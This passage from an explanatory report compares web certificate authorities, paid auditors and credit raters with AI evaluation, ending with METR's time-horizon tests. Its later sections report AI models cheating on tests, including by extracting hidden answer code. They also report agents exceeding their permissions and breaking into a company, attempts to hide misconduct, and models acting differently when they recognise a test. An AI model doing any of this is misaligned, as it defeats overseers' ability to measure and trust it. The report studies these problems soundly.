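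The browser makers have used this power against much bigger companies than DigiNotar. In 2017, after Symantec had repeatedly failed to issue and supervise certificates properly, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop accepting the company's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, the same year. Chrome dropped the old Symantec roots in late 2018, and other major browser makers also withdrew their trust. The gradual schedule gave websites time to find replacements, which DigiNotar's customers never had, but it also left users relying for months on an authority that Google had already judged unfit.

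Browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules in a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum. A rule passes only with at least two thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that only four browser makers, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, took part in an April 2025 vote on certificate lifetimes. Ordinary users have no vote, although they bear much of the harm when an authority fails.

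### Why certificates expire sooner

That vote cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47. No authority or browser maker voted against, though five authorities abstained. Helme, in *shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
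| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The Forum's main argument is that a certificate records facts as they were on the day of issue, and those facts can change. A company may sell its domain name while still holding a valid certificate for it, or a thief may copy its private key. Revocation is meant to deal with such cases, but the Forum thinks it doesn't protect users well enough. One page may load material from dozens of domains, and checking whether each certificate has been revoked slows the page down or gets no answer. The checks can also reveal which sites a person visits. The rules require authorities to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, but they don't always do so.

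Browser makers are improving revocation too. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025) reports the release of CRLite, which it describes as faster, more reliable and better for privacy than asking the certificate authority whether a certificate has been revoked. But these systems can help only after somebody has discovered the problem and revoked the certificate.

Expiry limits how long a stolen key is useful, even if nobody discovers the theft. A thief who steals a key on the certificate's first day can use it for up to 398 days under the old limit and 47 under the new one. If thefts are equally likely on any day of a certificate's life, the average time a thief can use the key falls from 199 days to about 24. The Forum is also reducing how long an authority may reuse an old check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10.

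The drawback is that websites must renew their certificates about eight times a year instead of once. They can manage that only if software handles the renewals, which is feasible because software can also check who controls a domain.

### Valid certificates on fraudulent sites

The system's designers would have liked to guarantee that users are talking to whoever they think they are. Laurie calls this impossible because a computer can't know what the user is thinking. The designers settled for showing that the user has reached the owner of the domain name in the address bar, which Laurie concedes is "a rather weak strategy".

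A fraudster can register a domain name that looks like a bank's, prove that he controls it, and get a valid certificate. The certificate authority has made no mistake, because it vouched only for control of the name. The browser's checks all succeed, and the victim's password travels over a secure connection to the fraudster. The bank may find the lookalike in a public log, but it then has to persuade somebody to shut the site down on grounds other than a faulty certificate. An extended validation certificate would give the victim more information about who runs the site, but a company with a verified legal identity can still cheat its customers.

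In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, a user's trust that nobody is impersonating the site can be warranted, because the browser would normally warn them if the certificate were wrong. Trust that the site is honest is unwarranted if it is based on the certificate.

### What AI certification can borrow

If AI certifiers recorded every certificate they issued in a public log, buyers could detect forgeries, and certifiers could not quietly delete embarrassing decisions. But the log would be much less useful for exposing certificates that a product did not deserve. Google can easily recognise a false Google web certificate because it knows which ones it requested, and it has a strong incentive to report it. An AI developer whose product passed a test it should have failed would rather keep quiet, so somebody else would need access to the product to repeat the test.

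AI certificates also need fast revocation and short lifetimes, because AI products change so often. Brundage and colleagues already want audit findings to lapse when conditions change. But renewal would take far more work than it does on the web. If an assessment took a team of experts six weeks, a 47-day certificate would keep them almost permanently busy with one product. Withdrawing a certificate from something people depend on can also be hard, as the DigiNotar case showed. A hospital that had built its emergency department around a certified model might ask to delay the withdrawal for months, and a regulator might well agree.

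The browser makers' power would be especially useful to copy. A few cloud providers, insurers or government purchasers could give AI companies a reason to get certified by refusing uncertified products, even where no law required certification. But some of them would have a conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft sell AI as well as making browsers, and a cloud company that rejected a popular model could lose far more money than a browser maker loses by removing a certificate authority.

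The biggest difference is that web certificates depend on a much narrower check. A computer can test in seconds whether someone controls a domain name, and everyone who runs the test should get the same yes-or-no answer. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is safe enough to use in a hospital. The web's methods therefore transfer best to equally narrow questions about AI, such as who published a model, which software a machine is running or whose agent is making a request. A signature could prove that a hospital is using exactly the model a certifier tested, but the hospital would still need another reason to trust the test.

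## Auditors and raters paid by those they judge

Website owners pay the authorities that certify them, but a browser maker can put a careless authority out of business by rejecting its certificates. Most people who rely on an audit or a rating have nobody that powerful to protect them. When a pension fund buys a bond because of its high credit rating, the bond's seller has usually chosen and paid the rating agency.

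### How the arrangement goes wrong

Suppose a factory has to hire an auditor to measure its smoke, and the smoke is over the legal limit. If the auditor reports this, the factory will probably hire someone else next year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains how competition makes this worse. An auditor can win clients through a reputation for leniency. One who agrees the result beforehand can also charge less, because he doesn't need to measure anything. Honest auditors then lose business even if nobody offers them a bribe.

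Fear for their reputation might keep auditors honest, but a bad verdict can take years to come to light. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl uses the history of rating agencies to argue against private verifiers for AI, and adds that the penalties for bad audits are often small. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed, paid a fine of $745,000. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, did lose its customers. But Scholl notes that governments have chosen not to destroy other large accounting firms, for fear that too few would remain. Lenders and shareholders bear much of the loss from a bad audit.

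A client who can shop around may get an inflated rating even from honest raters. Suppose each of three rating agencies independently has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving the top grade to a bond that doesn't deserve it. The seller would have a 20% chance of getting the top grade if it had to use one agency picked at random, but about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) if it could consult all three and publish only the best result.

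### Mortgage ratings before 2008

In the years before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold investors the right to the repayments. They divided each bundle into slices, called tranches, which took losses in a fixed order. In a $100 million bundle, for example, the lower tranches might absorb the first $20 million of losses, and investors in the top tranche would lose money only if losses went above that. The top tranche could therefore be much safer than the average loan in the bundle.

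Rating agencies gave many of these top tranches AAA, their highest grade, which meant they judged the risk of loss to be very small. The grade was only as reliable as the agency's estimate of how many borrowers might default at once, for instance if house prices fell nationwide. Many investors had no experience with mortgages and could not check this estimate themselves.

The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings, an arrangement known as "issuer pays". Scholl writes that if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the top three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from rating complex securities.

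*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that more than half of the structured finance securities that Moody's rated, a category that includes mortgage bundles, carried a AAA rating. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of these securities, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. The subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, says that Standard & Poor's downgraded or put under review more than 8,000 mortgage-related securities on one day in January 2008. Many holders sold securities that no longer counted as investment grade, which pushed prices down further. As with DigiNotar's certificates, the correction itself caused damage because so many people had relied on the original ratings.

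The subcommittee called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis", as HousingWire reported. But the number of downgrades shows only how many ratings the agencies lowered, not how much money investors eventually lost. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018) summarises research on mortgage securities without a government guarantee, which found that AAA securities backed by subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) performed better than other parts of that market between 2007 and 2013. This is a good reason to doubt that bad ratings alone set off the crisis. It doesn't clear the agencies, because an AAA rating was supposed to mean much more than doing better than other mortgage securities. The research also leaves out collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged tranches of other securities.

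Other studies give more direct evidence that payment affected the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's finding that one agency's internal monitoring staff judged CDOs more accurately than the business-oriented staff who rated them, and that the gap between the two judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

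The reforms mostly left the issuer-pays model in place. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. An agency presumably then lost less money by disappointing a client once, but the client could still go elsewhere next time. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated, but did little to change who paid for ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The Senate panel wanted the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to rank agencies by accuracy. That would help only if investors then refused bonds rated by the worst agencies.

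Investors could pay for ratings themselves, as they do at one of the agencies Strobl and Xia studied. But once a rating is widely known, others can use it for free, so each investor has a reason to let someone else pay. Verdicts are useful as infrastructure because they are widely shared, but this also makes it hard to charge the people who use them.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a different remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. In the group they studied, a private auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three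 years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use against polluters, so its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

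The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The new system made four changes:

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever they reported. This covered the average cost of a real audit and left a modest profit.
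3. *Back-checks.* Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

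To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of their spread, to compare pollutants measured in different units. They averaged the scores separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant that the auditor matched the back-checks overall, and a negative score meant that he had reported too little pollution. An auditor could offset a low reading with a high one, but he would have needed to know the true levels to do this reliably.

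Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the usual system. For smoke particles, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, with 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors had apparently been inventing numbers that looked compliant without attracting attention.

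The approximate results for all pollutants together, calculated from the researchers' estimates, were as follows:

| System | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many smoke readings just below the limit.

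Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they audited a plant under the new rules. This suggests that the same auditors told the truth more often when lying no longer helped them keep a client, and makes it unlikely that the new system succeeded only by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, with an average reading 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For one common measure of water pollution, at plants that discharged their waste without further treatment, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is larger than the legal limit of 30. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. The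 overall estimate is sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons for thinking the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, so an honest audit report posed little risk to them. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over.

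The plants got all the reforms as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the incentive helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They expect that higher fees alone would have failed, because auditors who faced no back-checks could have kept the money. Back-checks alone would have left auditors with a reason to please the plants that hired them. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers' rough estimate is a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

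### An overseer for financial auditors

After Enron, the US Congress left companies paying for their own audits but created a body to oversee the auditors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 established this body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), as a private nonprofit supervised by the SEC. SEC (2026) lists its main tasks as registering accounting firms, setting auditing standards, inspecting firms and disciplining them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had also recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but this did not become law.

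The board's inspectors look at how each firm is run and review some of its audits in detail. National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*, written by two lawyers after an evening with a board member, says they review 50 to 60 audits a year at each of the four biggest firms. The lawyers think auditors are cautious and request many documents largely because they know an inspector may later examine their work. This suggests inspections change what auditors do, but extra paperwork doesn't show that they miss fewer errors.

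The inspection results can't settle the matter either, because the board picks audits by risk and not at random. If inspectors find serious faults in 20 of 50 risky audits, the firm's ordinary audits may still be much better. If they find only ten the next year, the firm may have improved, or the inspectors may have picked easier cases. The random back-checks in Gujarat did not have this problem. The board also has no formal definition of "audit quality", which it is supposed to improve. In 2026 board member George Botic asked for public comment on whether it should define the term, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

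The board's future role is uncertain. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis as the board's new chairman. He had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the firms the board inspects. By March the board's budget had been cut, and the SEC was hiring for its own enforcement group to pursue auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) interprets this as a possible sign that the SEC will take over as the main enforcer against auditors. One argument for this is that the board must keep its investigations secret until it settles or decides a case. The SEC's chief accountant said that accounting firms therefore try to drag cases out, so that the public learns about them only years later.

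In June, PCAOB chair Logothetis set out plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it approved a five-year plan and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval. The board will direct enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). This is a sensible way to use a limited staff, but a careless audit may go unpunished until somebody has lost money.

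### A dispute over security reports

Companies that buy software often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor judges how well the seller protects data. The startup Delve sold software to speed up this process. In March 2026, anonymous former customers writing as DeepDelver (2026) accused Delve of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions, and alleged that audit firms approved the reports without real checks. They also claimed that 493 of the 494 reports they examined were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

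Delve disputes these allegations. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, since auditors may reasonably describe similar controls in similar ways. Invented evidence would be much more serious. An outside team could look for it by visiting a random sample of the companies to see whether the controls in their reports existed. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the reports may themselves be liable if the certifications turn out to be flawed.

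### How far the lessons apply to AI

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because people agree on how to measure pollution. A second team could sample the same pipe with the same equipment and compare the numbers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on interviews with professional AI testers, suggests that AI testing is far from this. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says she always has to help the client define what counts as good. Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, says that no hard standards define sufficient testing and that repeatable tests of AI agents are very difficult to do. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, so it has an interest in arguing that the field needs building up, but the testers themselves have little to gain from exaggerating the weaknesses of their own tests.

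Suppose one evaluator concludes that a model would not help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and another concludes that it might. They may have asked different questions or had different beginners in mind. The disagreement doesn't show that either was dishonest or careless, so a regulator could not fairly cut anyone's pay because of it.

Some narrower claims about AI can be checked by repeating the measurement, as smoke readings can. A second evaluator can run a fixed set of hacking tasks on the same version of a model, repeat them enough times to average out chance, and see whether the scores match. This would expose an evaluator who reported scores without running the tests, which is roughly what auditors seem to have done at many plants in Gujarat, but it would not show whether the tests were a good guide to danger.

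Random assignment and central payment don't require an agreed measure, so regulators could try them on AI evaluators sooner. An evaluator has less reason to please a company that can't dismiss it. But without back-checks, an evaluator with a guaranteed fee could do as little work as possible. Scholl also objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to improve testing. In Gujarat, pay for accuracy gave auditors another reason to do good work, but it relied on the back-checks.

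The small supply of evaluators is another obstacle to assigning them at random. In Gujarat, 42 firms were auditing the plants in the first year of the experiment, but Fathom says that a large company seeking an AI evaluation today calls one of a handful of recognised names, and that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might have to judge. If only three firms could test a frontier model and two already worked for its developer, choosing among them at random would achieve little. Evaluators also need time to understand a complicated system. For financial audits, where learning a client's books is costly, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

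Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat mainly at plants that risked being shut down or losing their electricity. If nobody can make an AI company withdraw or repair a dangerous model, a more honest evaluation may not change what the company does.

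## METR's time-horizon test and the limits of measuring AI systems

Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, people who test AI first have to choose what to measure. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which estimates how long a task an AI model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart of the results as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. METR was founded in 2023 and has about 30 staff. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits.

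### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the **50% time horizon** in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current four-step procedure.

1. *Collect tasks.* The current set has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.
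2. *Time people on them.* METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. *Run the model.* METR connects the model to software that gives it tools, and lets it try each task six times. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
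4. *Fit a curve.* The curve gives the model's chance of success for tasks of each length.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve depends on the logarithm of a task's length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. The chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% horizon and k describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. On eight-hour tasks it succeeds 20% of the time.

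The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the time an AI system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

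The people METR times are new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knew the code might need much less time.

### Growth since GPT-4

METR's estimates have risen from minutes to many hours since GPT-4 came out in March 2023:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
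| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 update. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported the figures for Opus 4.6. METR corrected a calculation error between the two publications, so the early and late rows are not strictly comparable.

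In the January update, the horizon doubled about every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

METR's estimates also depend on which tasks it uses. When it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

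In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace skilled workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, that METR timed too few people and that those people were not typical. METR had itself listed many of the ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, they involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, and very few carry a penalty for a mistake.

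Witkin's objections cast more doubt on the level of the horizon than on its growth. If every human time on METR's list were twice as long as it should be, correcting them would halve every model's horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong only if the percentage error changed with task length. METR knows least about the longest tasks, having measured human times for only five of the 31 that should take a person eight hours or more.

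The results may also not carry over to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### The test reaches its ceiling

METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of how much longer a task it could complete. That is why its interval extends to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote at the time that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

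METR had already increased its stock of long tasks from 14 to 31 in January, which lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a different problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these runs:

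| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts 270 hours at nearly seven working weeks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three ways of handling cheating runs is clearly right. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

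METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be correct, but a long-term trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, which is what a regulator would want a test to detect.

### Faulty tests and changing test conditions

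The tests contain mistakes. When METR revised its set in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53, about 40% in total. Some had confusing instructions, some were easy to cheat on, and some had faulty scoring. In other cases METR only updated its figure for how long the task takes a human.

Two other well-known tests had similar trouble. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. These faults, in about 82 problems, could take up to 16 percentage points off the score of a model that solved everything. OpenAI also found that leading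 models had seen some of the problems during training, which would push scores up, but not necessarily by the same amount.

A score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, keeps track of its work and gives it tools. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with another. By contrast, when METR changed its test software in January, its estimates moved by amounts well within their uncertainty.

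Both Astra scores can be correct, since a customer who uses the model with the better harness may get the better performance. But a certificate that listed "99.9%" without specifying the harness would mislead a customer who used a different one.

### Capability and trustworthiness

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not be enough for a hospital to decide whether to trust a model. Mehrotra and colleagues cite Malle's list of five elements of trustworthiness: competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity. A time horizon measures competence and a little of reliability, so two models with the same time horizon may still differ in benevolence or ethical integrity.

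If METR had counted cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked more than twenty times as capable as it did under the usual rule. The cheating would then have improved the model's standing with any buyer who saw only that number.

METR acknowledges this limit. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on capability rather than alignment (whether a system's aims and conduct match what people intend). METR considered lack of capability the more important barrier to an AI catastrophe at present. A model too weak to do great damage is fairly safe whatever its tendencies, so a low score can be good evidence of safety. That reasoning does not apply to high scores, so it will offer less assurance as models improve. In September, METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in AI research and development and stated that it did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment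 properties.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose supplementing benchmark scores with a profile of how a model behaves. They would measure whether its confidence matches its accuracy, whether it gives in when a user insists on something false, and whether it changes its answer when someone rephrases the question. A profile might show, for example, that one model is more accurate than another but also easier to talk into a mistake.

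A hospital would find this much more useful than a ranking. A doctor who wrongly suspects an allergy needs a model that will disagree with her, and a high score on medical questions doesn't show that it will. But conduct is harder to test than skill, because a model can fake caution more easily than it can fake solving a hard problem on a test without loopholes. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a model may learn to say "I may be wrong" without getting better at judging when it is wrong.

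### What a clean record can prove

Trustworthiness often depends on rare events. A bank may not mind if its AI agent sometimes writes a clumsy email, but it will mind if the agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account even once in 10,000 payments.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

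(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, known as the **rule of three**, means that a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The last column shows how many failures the bound would still allow in a day of one million actions.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
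|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

METR makes roughly 1,000 runs to estimate one model's time horizon, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. If a safety test of the same size found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3/n, where n is the number of trials. At that bound, a system used a million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day. The true number might be far lower, or zero, but the test could not show that. One failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester would then need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

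Testers rarely have independent trials, either. They learn less from six attempts at the same task than from one attempt at each of six tasks, because a model that succeeds at a task once will often succeed at it every time. The 30,000 trials would have to be about as varied as the work the system will do.

Mistakes in a test matter more as the required failure rate falls. If one answer in 100 on the answer key is wrong, a tester can't confirm an error rate of 1 in 10,000 without rechecking the key. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% time horizon, which would require many more tasks and be more sensitive to any broken ones.

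Safeguards can make up for some of this. If a second system caught 99 out of every 100 failures, whatever their cause, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would lead to harm once in a million actions. Somebody would still have to test the second system, including whether it misses the cases the first one gets wrong.

The same caution applies when a developer reports a rate of zero. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that Astra did so 0% of the time. That difference is far too large to be luck unless there were very few trials. But zero failures in 100 trials would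 still be consistent with a true rate of 3%, so the public would need the number of trials to know which failure rates the result rules out.

### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption may not hold if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called **evaluation awareness**. Its test results may then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use, just as a critic's review tells other diners little if the restaurant recognised her and cooked her a better meal.

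Suppose a model does something forbidden in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real work and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, its failure rate in tests will be 0.1%. A tester who does 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the rate is below 0.3%, although it is 1% in real work.

More testing doesn't solve this problem. After 30,000 runs, the tester would have seen about 30 failures and could estimate the rate quite precisely at 0.1%, which would still be ten times too low.

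Evaluators have some evidence that this is already a concern. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that evaluators worry about models changing their behaviour to pass. It also quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that because models are so aware, "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

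Researchers can't easily tell how often this happens. They can count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but they will miss the cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. They can also ask a model to sort records of tests from records of real work. That measures whether the model can tell them apart, but not whether it acts on the difference.

Evaluation awareness makes improvement hard to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly open in its cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because if OpenAI could catch these faults, it would probably also catch worse ones, such as a systematic effort to gain power. METR said it could be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR already included attempts to hide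 misconduct.

On this reasoning, Astra's 0% could mean either that OpenAI made the model better at staying within its permissions or that the model became better at recognising this kind of test. The first seems more likely to account for most of the change, since OpenAI was trying to achieve it, but the test result alone can't rule out the second. If visible faults are reassuring and their absence is worrying, as METR argues, a developer can hardly produce a test result that settles the matter. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether models are simply getting better at evading the monitors.

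Some researchers are less pessimistic about what the tests have already shown. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. But he thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't cheat in pursuit of any long-term goal beyond the task. If he is right, the cheating on METR's tasks is much less dangerous than cheating that serves a hidden long-term goal, though a hospital still wouldn't want a model that cheats.

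### How measurement could improve

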